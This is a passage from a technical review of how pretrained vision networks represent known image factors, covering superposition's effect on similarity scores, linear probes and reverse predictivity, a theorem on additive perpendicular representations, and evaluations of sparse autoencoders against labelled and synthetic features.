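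Superposition can also affect scores that don't depend on individual units. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), for example, measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of images, then correlates these similarities between two networks. Rotating a network's units doesn't change the RSA score, but Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition does. Under their assumptions, the score depends only on the overlaps between feature directions within each network. The linear form of *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), another common score, has the same limit, and predicting one network's activations from the other's by linear regression has a similar problem.

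If two networks each store the same n features along independent random directions in m units, and m is much smaller than n, the expected RSA score is about m/n. With 1,000 features and 100 units, a more exact formula gives 0.09, even though the two networks store identical features. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features, and the scores closely matched their predictions.

A pair of networks that shares fewer features can even score higher than a pair that shares more. If we extend the same calculation, two networks with 300 units each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the pair with identical features and 100 units. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations. A higher score can therefore reflect less compression rather than more shared features.

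Liu and colleagues also trained networks to compress sparse features so that a paired decoder could recover them. As compression increased, the raw activations of two networks became less similar. But the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, until the networks had too few units for the features to be recovered. SAEs trained without access to the true features restored much of the lost similarity, though not all of it.

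Their evidence from real networks is weaker. They compared DINO, which learns from images without labels, with CLIP, which learns from images and captions. For most of the layers they tested, one network's SAE latents predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But they had trained the SAEs jointly, so that each network's latents could also reconstruct the other network's activations, which favours this result. The SAEs also had twice as many latents as the networks had units, which gave the regression more inputs. The improvement is consistent with superposition, but the joint training and extra latents could explain part of it.

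Both studies assume that different networks pack their features differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge evidence against this from neuroscience, where some cells respond very similarly across individuals and even species. Networks that share a privileged basis might also pack their features similarly, and raw scores would then fall less.

The problem also affects methods that select models by agreement between random seeds, such as the ranking Duan and colleagues developed for VAEs. Two wide networks trained with different seeds on photographs could store the same features, including every factor a researcher later tests, and still have units that hardly match.

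## What pretrained vision models show on factor datasets

Researchers have scored thousands of small VAEs unit by unit against known factors, but hardly any networks pretrained on photographs. Most studies of pretrained networks fit linear probes or compare directions instead, and rotating the network's activation space would not change their results. These methods can show how a network arranges the factors, but not whether any factor has its own unit.

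### Scores for single units

Few studies have directly measured how well units in pretrained vision models align with known factors, and their results are mostly inconclusive. One is the comparison by Eastwood and colleagues described earlier, which left open how well the units of a ResNet18 align with the factors.

*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports another, for features from DINO, a network trained on images without labels. On a textured version of dSprites, the features had a MIG of 3 per cent, while a code learned from them reached 40 per cent. On OMES, which measures both modularity and compactness, the features scored 26 per cent and the learned code 55 per cent. The researchers left DCI out of this comparison because they considered it unfair between codes of different widths. MIG also has a problem with wide layers, as explained earlier, so one would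 expect a score of about 3 per cent whether or not each DINO unit tracks a single factor.

Some higher scores come from codes built on top of pretrained features. Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (2020), in *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge*, trained a β-VAE to reconstruct the features of networks pretrained on ImageNet instead of the images. On the photographs of MPI3D, its latent variables scored 0.53 on DCI and 0.29 on MIG. For a later entry, they first fine-tuned the pretrained network to predict the factors of the rendered versions of MPI3D. DCI rose to 0.81, but MIG only to 0.30. MIG may have stayed low because the β-VAE had 16 latent variables for seven factors, so several could have encoded the same factor and no other, as in the redundant toy code. These results show that a small VAE can separate the factors when it starts from pretrained features, but the pretrained units may not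 have been aligned with the factors, because the VAE's noise favours particular axes and could have produced the alignment.

A less direct test compares units between networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, single units recover single factors. If this happens in two networks, a unit that recovers a single factor in one should have a counterpart in the other. The paper tested this on four vision networks, including a ResNet-50 and a DINOv2. It scored each unit's selectivity with an existing measure, then found the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network. More selective units had closer counterparts in all twelve ordered pairs of networks, and the same trend appeared between two macaques' neurons.

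Shared units are some evidence against arbitrary axes, because independently rotated networks would not be expected to share them. But the true factors of photographs are unknown, so a shared unit could equally track a mixture of factors that is useful in both networks.

### What training on labels can determine

One theoretical result suggests why directions might match factors even if units do not. A classifier ends with a linear step. For each class y, it computes a score from the activations f(x) and converts the scores into probabilities, so that for any class y and a reference class 0

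log [p(y | x) / p(0 | x)] = (w_y − w₀) · f(x) + b_y − b₀

Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to cancel it leaves every probability unchanged. The labels can therefore determine the activations only up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation.

Under strong assumptions, the labels do determine that much. Suppose that the true log-odds between classes are weighted sums of the factors plus constants, and that the classifier has learned the true probabilities exactly. Each class then gives an equation that sets a weighted sum of the activations equal to a weighted sum of the factors. If the layer has d units, and d of these equations have linearly independent weights, solving them gives

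f(x) = Az + c

If the classes also depend on the factors in enough different ways, the matrix A loses no information and a linear probe recovers every factor. Kutluozen and colleagues credit Roeder, Metz and Kingma with formal conditions for recovery up to a linear map.

Eastwood and colleagues connect such guarantees to their scores. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. Concluding that each unit holds a different factor also requires perfect disentanglement and completeness, and as many units as factors.

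The assumptions rarely hold for networks trained on ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent equations, but a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in the layer before its classifier. The argument also gives no reason to expect a factor that doesn't affect the label, such as an object's position, to be decodable at all.

Position is nonetheless easy to decode. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted linear probes for the 12 positions in SVG-World, their dataset of cartoon scenes with several objects. Probes on DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify photographs, explained 89 per cent of the variance in position, compared with 55 per cent for an untrained copy. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 93 per cent with training and 95 per cent without. Probes on the raw pixels of downsized images explained 99.5 per cent. These results provide little support for the idea that learning to classify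 makes factors linearly decodable.

### Why an untrained network can pass

Each unit of an untrained network computes an arbitrary but fixed function of the image. A linear probe fits a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough units the sum can approximate almost any smooth function, including one that returns the value of a factor. Kutluozen and colleagues give a version of a known theorem in which halving the permitted error at most doubles the number of random units needed.

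To test whether this matters at realistic widths, they passed two factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small ReLU network. With the network untrained, about 100 units were enough for an almost perfect linear probe.

They then trained the same kind of network to report the two factors. At a width of 1,024 units, probes recovered both factors perfectly whether or not the network had been trained. But the two factors accounted for 99 per cent of the activations' variance in the network trained with strong weight decay, 78 per cent in the one trained without it, and about 20 per cent in the untrained network. In the untrained network, the factors were only a small part of a curved arrangement of activations, and the probe did not use the rest.

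A probe's accuracy also depends on its settings. In SVG-World, an untrained DINOv3 seemed to encode only 33 per cent of the variance in position when the penalty on the probe's weights was fixed. Tuning the penalty doubled this to 66 per cent, but raised the figure for the pretrained network only from 88 to 91 per cent. The fixed penalty had restricted the untrained network's probe more because that network's activations varied much less than the pretrained network's.

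Pretraining still makes a difference for small details. On images of a single cartoon face, probes predicted the face's position, size and skin colour as well from an untrained network as from a pretrained one. For eye shape, mouth shape and eye colour, probes explained at most 23 per cent of the variance without pretraining and between 67 and 99 per cent with it.

### How much of the activations the factors explain

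*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around. Instead of predicting the factors from the activations, researchers predict the activations from a weighted sum of the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of f(x) left unexplained) / (total variance of f(x))

Both variances are summed over all units. A high value means that a linear function of the factors explains most of the layer's variance.

Reverse predictivity has an upper limit. Weighted sums of r factors can vary in at most r independent directions, so they can explain no more of a layer's variance than its r leading principal components do. If the top 12 components hold 60 per cent of the variance, then 12 factors can explain at most 60 per cent, however well the network represents them. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse predictivity divided by this limit.

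Their third measure, *spectral concentration*, takes the r leading components, rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each one's variance that is linear in the factors. It is 1 if the factors fully account for the directions in which the activations vary most, however much variance those directions contain.

None of these measures tests whether factors align with units. In a hypothetical layer of 768 units, six units each track a different one of six factors, while the other 762 carry unrelated information with ten times the variance. A linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, but reverse predictivity is below 0.1 per cent, a tenth of its ceiling, and spectral concentration is 0. Rotating the whole layer would destroy the alignment without changing any of these numbers.

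The table compares each pretrained network, DINOv3 and CLIP, with untrained networks of the same design. In each cell, the first number is for the pretrained network and the second is for the untrained ones. CelebA is a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

| Images | Network | Variance of factors explained by a linear probe | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
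| SVG-World | DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| SVG-World | CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D, realistic renderings | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
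| MPI3D, realistic renderings | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 |

On SVG-World, pretraining raised reverse predictivity in all six transformers tested. It also moved the factors into the leading components. Pretrained DINOv3 needed its top 17 components to capture 90 per cent of the variance that the factors could predict, while untrained copies needed between 55 and 59. Raw pixels had a reverse predictivity of 0.17 and reached 42 per cent of their ceiling, which is more than either network in the table. Pretraining therefore did not make the factors more prominent than they already were in the image.

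The factors accounted for less of the variance in larger models. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the variance in the factors that a linear probe explained rose from 86 to 91 per cent, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Larger networks probably have room to represent more information other than the factors.

### When untrained networks score higher

On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3 had much higher reverse predictivity than the pretrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the images. Each shows a single object on a plain background, so little varies apart from the factors, and an untrained network's activations stay close to its input. These activations also vary in very few directions. The *participation ratio*, which roughly counts the directions that carry substantial variance, was 1.9 for the untrained DINOv3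 on dSprites and 4.4 for the pretrained one.

Their explanation fits 3D Shapes well, because a weighted sum of the factors explains 84 per cent of the variance of the raw pixels. It is less complete for dSprites, where the figure is only 21 per cent for pixels but 61 per cent for the untrained DINOv3. The network must have concentrated the variance further, perhaps by responding mainly to how much white the image contains, which depends on the shape's size. The untrained CLIP's activations on dSprites were instead spread over many directions, and pretraining raised its reverse predictivity.

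On the MPI3D renderings, whether pretrained or untrained DINOv3 has the higher reverse predictivity depends on whether the scores are divided by their ceilings. Before division, the untrained network scored 0.40 and the pretrained network 0.19. Their ceilings were 0.96 and 0.35, and the untrained network's was high because so few directions carried its variance. After division, the pretrained network was ahead by 0.53 to 0.42. Recoding the factors can also reverse the order, as it did for DINOv3 on 3D Shapes. Only four of the six pairs of network and dataset kept the same order under all three codings the researchers tried. They conclude that reverse predictivity describes how a particular list of factors fits a network and does not measure the network's quality.

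The probe results on dSprites are low partly because of how the researchers coded rotation. They used a sine and a cosine, which an image of a square or an ellipse does not determine. Even perfect knowledge of the visible shape would therefore explain only about a third of the variance in those two numbers, and about 73 per cent on average over all five predicted numbers. DINOv3 reached 42 per cent and CLIP 30 per cent, both below the 50 per cent that a linear probe gets from raw pixels. On the MPI3D renderings, both models did better than raw pixels, which reached 64 per cent.

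### Additive and perpendicular directions

The direction for one factor may also depend on the values of the others. A weighted sum might predict colour correctly for squares and circles in the training images but fail on a new combination of factor values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what arrangement of activations would prevent this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*.

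They keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier for each factor on some of the possible combinations. They then impose three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: the classifiers leave room in activation space for every combination of factor values.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations get all the combinations right.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every image.

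The theorem covers factors with two values each. A permitted subset can be any that contains one more than half of the combinations, or it can be one starting combination plus the combinations that differ from it in a single factor. If gradient descent on the usual logistic loss meets all three requirements, the activations are a sum of one vector per factor, and the step from one value of a factor to the other is perpendicular to the corresponding step for every other factor.

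The toy factors of colour and shape show how the proof works. Each permitted subset has three of the four images:

1. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary lies midway between the two classes at their closest points.
2. In any subset of three, one image is the only example of its colour, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin. By stability, the boundary is the same for every subset. Since each of the four images is the lone example in some subset, all four lie on the edges. The colour score is therefore the same for both red images, and likewise for both blue ones.
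3. Train on the two circles and the red square. The closest red point to the blue circle might be a blend of the red circle and the red square. Training on the two circles and the blue square gives a similar blend of blue images closest to the red circle. Because the boundary is the same, the two blends must add up to the sum of the two circles. Their shape scores can then match only if neither blend contains any square.
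4. The step from the blue circle to the red circle is therefore perpendicular to the colour boundary and as long as the margin is wide. The same is true for the squares, so changing colour always adds the same vector. A change of shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so its vector is perpendicular to the one for colour.

A classifier can mislabel an unseen combination of factors even when each factor change adds a fixed vector, if those vectors aren't at right angles. In one example, the blue circle is at (u1, u2) = (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (0.6, 1) and the red square at (1.6, 1). Changing colour always adds (1, 0), and changing shape always adds (0.6, 1). The weighted sum u1 − 0.6 × u2 separates the colours perfectly. But if the blue square is missing from training, a widest-margin classifier puts its boundary at u1 = 0.5 and calls the blue square red. It labels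 the red square correctly when that is the missing image instead. With a smaller overlap between the two vectors, every image would be on the correct side, but the boundary would still change with the training subset, which violates stability.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued factors, that additive and perpendicular vectors are enough to meet the requirements. A separate result is that linear classifiers need at least k dimensions to handle every combination of k factors. For instance, three straight boundaries divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued factors have eight combinations. Superposition can still fit many features into fewer dimensions because sparse features rarely occur in all combinations.

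The theorem depends heavily on stability, which is a strict requirement. Without it, classifiers can be perfect on every combination even though the activations are not additive. The researchers describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. They also note that the theorem assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, whereas a real network learns its activations once from one dataset.

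The rotated toy code satisfies the theorem just as the aligned one does, because rotating every activation vector preserves sums and right angles. The directions therefore have to be perpendicular to meet the requirements, but they don't have to align with individual units.

### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely pretrained networks match this arrangement. They tested several generations of CLIP and DINO, as well as SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from images and captions. Their images came from MPI3D, the animal set of PUG, and dSprites. They added ten colours to dSprites and kept only rotations below 90 degrees, so that no square or ellipse looks the same at two different rotations. They describe their MPI3D images as the complex version, but the factor counts they list match the earlier versions.

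To find the vector for a factor value, such as "red", they averaged the activations of all images with that value. They then predicted each image's activations by adding the vectors for its factor values. Before computing the fit, they kept only the part of activation space that linear probes for the factors use and rescaled its directions to equal variance. Without rescaling, one dominant factor can hide a poor fit for the others. In one constructed example, a code with no information about its second factor had a fit of 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

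Depending on the dataset, the fit was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained networks and between 0.12 and 0.42 for an untrained network. Every pretrained network did better than the untrained one on the same images. But about half of the variance remained unexplained, even in the part of the space selected for its relation to the factors. The effect of a colour change on the activations must therefore depend partly on the other factors.

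The directions for different factors were close to perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, was between 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the untrained network. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions their average is about 0.03, so the factor directions overlap more than random ones.

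The overlap may be higher in the untrained network because its activations vary in fewer directions. Random directions have an average overlap of 0.32 in about seven dimensions, and of 0.1 in about 64. The participation ratios that Kutluozen and colleagues measured suggest that the activations of many untrained transformers vary in only a few directions on these images. Training may therefore have reduced the overlap partly by spreading activations over more directions, and not only by separating the factors.

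Directions for different values of the same factor had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.55. The average would be 1 if a factor moved the activations along a single straight line. According to Uselis and colleagues, an ordered factor such as position typically spans up to four dimensions, and often no more than two. A single unit could therefore track such a factor only in part, even if the network's axes were ideally placed.

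### Does the arrangement help with new combinations?

Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three datasets, networks with a better additive fit were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The relation held when they varied the size of the training set, though it flattened where most networks were already close to perfect. They also cite a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues, which found that CLIP models with higher DCI scores were better at recognising unusual pairs of attributes and objects. They object that the study estimated the directions from isolated words or images, which presupposes that the activations are additive.

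The correlation does not show that the additive arrangement causes the better performance, because a generally stronger network could do well on both measures. Building the separation into a model tests this more directly. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that on Cars3D, a model designed to keep the factors apart classified 73 per cent of unseen combinations correctly, about 14 percentage points more than the best ordinary network, but was only slightly ahead on familiar combinations. Such a model may differ from ordinary networks in other ways, so this result supports the causal claim without proving it.

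Probes can also succeed on new combinations when the network itself is untrained. Kutluozen and colleagues held out half of the combinations of two factors in a chessboard pattern, and their probes performed almost as well on those combinations. On 3D Shapes, the probe explained 95 per cent of the variance on held-out combinations with pretrained DINOv3 and 96 per cent with an untrained copy. A test on such simple images therefore can't show whether pretraining taught a network to separate the factors.

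Transfer between drawing styles was harder. The researchers fitted probes for position in one style of SVG-World and applied them to the other. With DINOv3 activations averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The pretrained directions carried over in part, and better than the untrained ones. But CLIP transferred hardly better than its untrained copy, at 0.34 against 0.31, and a pretrained ResNet-50 did worse than an untrained one.

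### Reconciling the two sets of results

Uselis and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks partly satisfy the conditions in their theorem and may come closer to satisfying them as they scale. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that known factors explain only a modest share of what pretrained networks represent, and that in one model family this share shrinks as the models grow. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different parts of the activations.

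Uselis and colleagues first select the part of the space that the probes use, so their fit describes how the factors are arranged within that part. Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much the factors contribute relative to everything else. In the imaginary layer with six factor units and 762 others, the additive fit would be perfect and the factor directions exactly perpendicular, but reverse predictivity would be almost zero.

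The two groups also represent factors differently. Uselis and colleagues give every factor value its own vector, so ten positions may lie along any curve. Kutluozen and colleagues describe position by a single number, which forces it onto a straight line. If the activations trace a curve as an object moves, the first method can capture it fully, while the second leaves much of it unexplained.

Together, the two studies make it likely that pretrained networks represent many factors as roughly additive contributions in fairly distinct directions. Neither study compares units with other directions, so both could have produced the same results whether every factor had its own unit or none did.

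### The objection from unfamiliar images

Because dSprites images look so unlike their training data, pretrained networks might represent shape and position quite differently in these images than in photographs. Results on dSprites would then be better evidence of how the networks process unusual inputs than of how they normally work.

The results support part of this objection. Untrained networks often outscored pretrained ones in reverse predictivity on the standard generated datasets, but on CelebA, pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling and untrained ones only 7 to 11 per cent. A researcher who looked only at 3D Shapes would misjudge the effect of pretraining on photographs.

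But the amount of variation that the factors don't explain seems to matter more than how realistic the images look. SVG-World's cartoons don't look like photographs either, yet the results for them resemble those for CelebA. A weighted sum of the 12 positions explains 17 per cent of the pixel variance in SVG-World, while the factors explain 84 per cent in 3D Shapes.

PUG's images are more realistic and its factor values are still exact, so it tests the effect of realism more directly. Uselis and colleagues found the same moderate additive fit on PUG as on dSprites and MPI3D, and the same link with accuracy on new combinations. The link also appeared when they used CLIP's own text descriptions as classifiers, both on PUG and on a set of unusual pairs of attributes and objects. These results make it less likely that the partly additive arrangement is peculiar to sprites. However, most of PUG's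 variety comes from 68 animals and 64 backgrounds, so it provides little information about how networks represent continuous factors in realistic scenes.

CelebA has real photographs but a weaker list of factors. People chose its 40 attributes, many of which tend to occur together, and the list omits most of what differs between two portraits. Linear probes on pretrained networks explained only about 40 per cent of the attributes' variance. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, since yes-or-no answers record features such as nose shape only crudely. Researchers can separate label error from the network's own error when a program has recorded every factor exactly, but not when they use photographs.

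## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the factors

When units are mixed because of superposition, rotating them cannot separate the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them by learning more directions than the layer has units, ideally one for each feature. Researchers can then score the SAE's latents instead of the layer's units. Longon and colleagues compared SAE latents between networks, which doesn't show whether the latents match known factors. Direct tests suggest that SAEs recover rare yes-or-no features moderately well. Dense, continuous factors, such as those in dSprites, don't fit the assumptions behind SAEs well.

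### How an SAE chooses its directions

Write h for the activation vector of one image, s for the SAE's code and ĥ for its reconstruction of h. Then

s = σ(E(h − b))

ĥ = Ds + b

E and b are weights and constants that the SAE learns, and σ is a nonlinear function. D is the dictionary. It has one column for each latent, usually more columns than the layer has units, and each column is a direction of length 1. In the simplest SAE, σ is a ReLU, and training minimises

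‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge for active latents.

A TopK SAE replaces this penalty with a fixed limit, so its σ keeps the K largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some images can use more latents than others, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activations several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that contain it, which encourages the smallest group to represent the most general features.

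The penalty on latent activity makes an SAE favor certain axes. Suppose two features never occur together, and one adds (1, 0) to the activations while the other adds (0, 1). If the dictionary contains these directions, an image with the first feature needs one latent with a value of 1. If the dictionary directions are at 45 degrees to the features instead, the same image needs two latents at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary matches the features.

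### Matching latents to labels

An SAE's latents come in no particular order and usually outnumber the labels, so a researcher has to decide which latent to score for each label. Klotz and colleagues do this in two ways in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026). Both use yes-or-no labels and count a latent as on whenever its value is above zero. The agreement between a latent and a label is the F1 score:

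F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

One-to-one matching picks the latent with the highest F1 for each label. This is harsh if the SAE has split a feature, so that one latent responds to some of its examples and another latent to the rest. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match labels to groups of latents, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the label.
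2. Set aside the labelled images on which that latent is on.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the labelled images that remain.
4. Count the group as on whenever any of its members is on, and keep adding latents until the group's F1 stops rising or the group reaches a size limit, which was three in the main experiments.

For example, suppose that 100 images show a bird with a striped belly. Latent P is on for 60 of them, latent Q for 50 and latent R for 30, and none is on for any other image. P has the highest F1, at 0.75, followed by Q at 0.67 and R at 0.46. But Q shares 45 of its images with P, so P and Q together reach 0.79. R shares none with P, so P and R together reach 0.95, and the procedure picks R second.

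F1 is more informative for rare labels than for common ones. A latent that is always on scores 0.67 for a label that applies to half the images, but about 0.10 for one that applies to 5 per cent. Larger dictionaries also make chance matches more likely, because there are more latents to choose from. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

### Collages with known objects

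Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested whether SAEs could give known objects their own latents. They built twelve sets of 2,000 images. Each image is a collage of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from the set's 9 to 20 possible objects. They passed the collages through a pretrained vision network and trained an SAE on its activations, with as many latents as the set had objects. For each object, they then found the latent and cut-off that most accurately predicted whether the object was in an image.

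Across four networks, three ordinary kinds of SAE had average accuracies between 0.80 and 0.83, and PCA and ICA did about as well (0.80 to 0.84). These scores are less impressive than they seem, because most objects are absent from most images. If every object appears equally often, always answering "absent" has an accuracy of 0.56 with 9 possible objects and 0.80 with 20.

The researchers' own method, the archetypal SAE, did much better, with accuracies of 0.95 to 0.96. It requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or of cluster centres that summarise them. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from these averages, did almost as well. Always predicting "absent" would not produce accuracies this high, so the latents must have separated most of the objects.

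The benchmark makes the task easier than it would be on photographs. The researchers gave the SAE the number of objects to find, which nobody knows for a network trained on photographs. The layer had several hundred units and could represent the twenty objects without overlap, so the SAE never had to recover more features than the layer had units. An object is also either present or absent, unlike size and position, which vary continuously.

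Fel and colleagues also checked whether dictionaries contain the directions that a classifier uses to recognise its classes. For each class, they took the largest cosine similarity between the classifier's weights and any dictionary direction. For the convolutional network ConvNeXt, this averaged 0.17 for a TopK SAE with 512 latents and did not improve when the number of latents grew to about 32,000. The relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.56 at the larger size.

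The paper also makes a claim about stability, meaning whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same dictionary. On DINOv2 activations, matched directions from two TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this advantage to initialisation. All the archetypal runs use the same cluster centres as their initial dictionary, so their dictionaries are identical before training starts.

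To test this, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres. On DINOv2 activations, the resulting dictionaries had an average cosine distance of 0.07 from each other, compared with 0.24 for archetypal SAEs and 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. On a small language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts were further apart than ordinary ones, at 0.35 compared with 0.17. The experiments used only one class of image (rabbits) and one layer of the language model, but they show that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the archetypal constraint.

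This criticism does not apply directly to the collage results, because Brzozowski and Chung did not rerun that benchmark. Testing an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres there too would show how much of the improvement in accuracy comes from the constraint and how much from a good starting point.

### Photographs that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label without responding to the attribute itself. For example, if a bird species always has a spotted breast, a latent for that species will partly match the label "spotted breast". Changing only the breast in an image would show whether the latent responds to the spots or to the species.

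Klotz and colleagues made such changes with an AI image editor. They used images from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labeled with attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labeled with the objects they contain. They changed one attribute in each bird photograph they edited, trying to preserve everything else, and removed every instance of one kind of object from each scene they edited. They checked the results with an automatic classifier and by eye.

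They matched latents to labels on the original photographs and then tested whether the matched latents responded to the edits. If an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, at least one latent in the group for "spotted" should switch on, and every latent in the group for "solid" should switch off. The change in each group is 1, 0 or −1. TAPAScore is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

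The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP activations. On COCO, larger dictionaries matched the labels better until the scores levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. The response to edits also improved up to about that size, then declined for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, it declined only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents when matched in groups, though their response was weaker overall.

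The results for birds depended more on the type of SAE. With TopK, label matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Both measures peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, then declined together. JumpReLU's response to edits stayed fairly steady when the researchers used groups. A larger dictionary can therefore improve label matching while weakening the response to edits, but it does not always do so.

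A likely reason is that a large dictionary contains more latents for narrow categories, such as single species, whose labels happen to agree. Such latents would improve the match on ordinary photographs but would not respond to an edit that leaves the species unchanged. For birds, SAEs that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to edits. For scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

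Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for every type of SAE on both collections. But the groups did much worse than linear probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs isolated only part of the information in the activations.

A full grid such as dSprites allows this kind of test without an image editor, because every image has others that differ from it in exactly one factor.

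Klotz and colleagues also tested whether existing scores could distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. One of these scores comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses another network to measure how similar the images that activate a latent are. In that paper, the best latents of BatchTopK SAEs trained on CLIP scored between 0.57 and 1.00, compared with 0.01 for the best original units. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases.

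But when Klotz and colleagues averaged this score over all latents, it barely differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. They acknowledge that the score's creators did not design it to rate whole SAEs. A second score, which uses a predictor trained to link latents to labels, failed the same check on birds but passed it on scenes. A third, which measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbours in the SAE's code, was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones. Label matching and TAPAScore were both clearly lower for untrained SAEs.

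*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found similar problems with scores for language-model SAEs. It reports that two scores based on deleting latents could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. The most reliable score measured how well a simple probe could predict many different labels from a few latents. In both studies, comparing with known labels was more trustworthy than some of the less direct measures.

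### Activations with known directions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations themselves so that they would know the direction of each feature, which cannot be determined from labels alone. They chose a direction for each of 50 to 10,000 features, gave a few features random values between 0 and 1, and added up the directions, weighted by those values. They always used fewer units than features, so the features were in superposition. Some combinations of features appeared only in the test data.

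Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew the true directions, so they could test the dictionary and the encoder separately. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the code with the lowest sum of reconstruction error and activity penalty for each activation vector. FISTA still needs a dictionary, but it doesn't depend on what an encoder learned from the training combinations.

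| Dictionary | How the code is found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | Close to perfect for every number of features |
| Learned by the SAE | SAE's encoder | Poor recovery of the features |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | No meaningful improvement |
| Learned by an older method | FISTA | Good with up to about 500 features, poor with 10,000 |

With the true directions, a classifier that used the recovered codes was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, so the problem was solvable. A better way of finding the codes could not fix the SAE's dictionary, because if a dictionary direction lies halfway between the directions of two features, no encoder can make its latent represent just one of them.

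The older method in the table alternates between finding the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. With up to 500 features, it led to 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. In a test with 100 features and 47 units, its codes reached a correlation of 0.98 with the true features after about 1,000 examples, whereas SAEs still fell short with more data. But with 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. None of the methods that had to learn a dictionary succeeded at the largest sizes.

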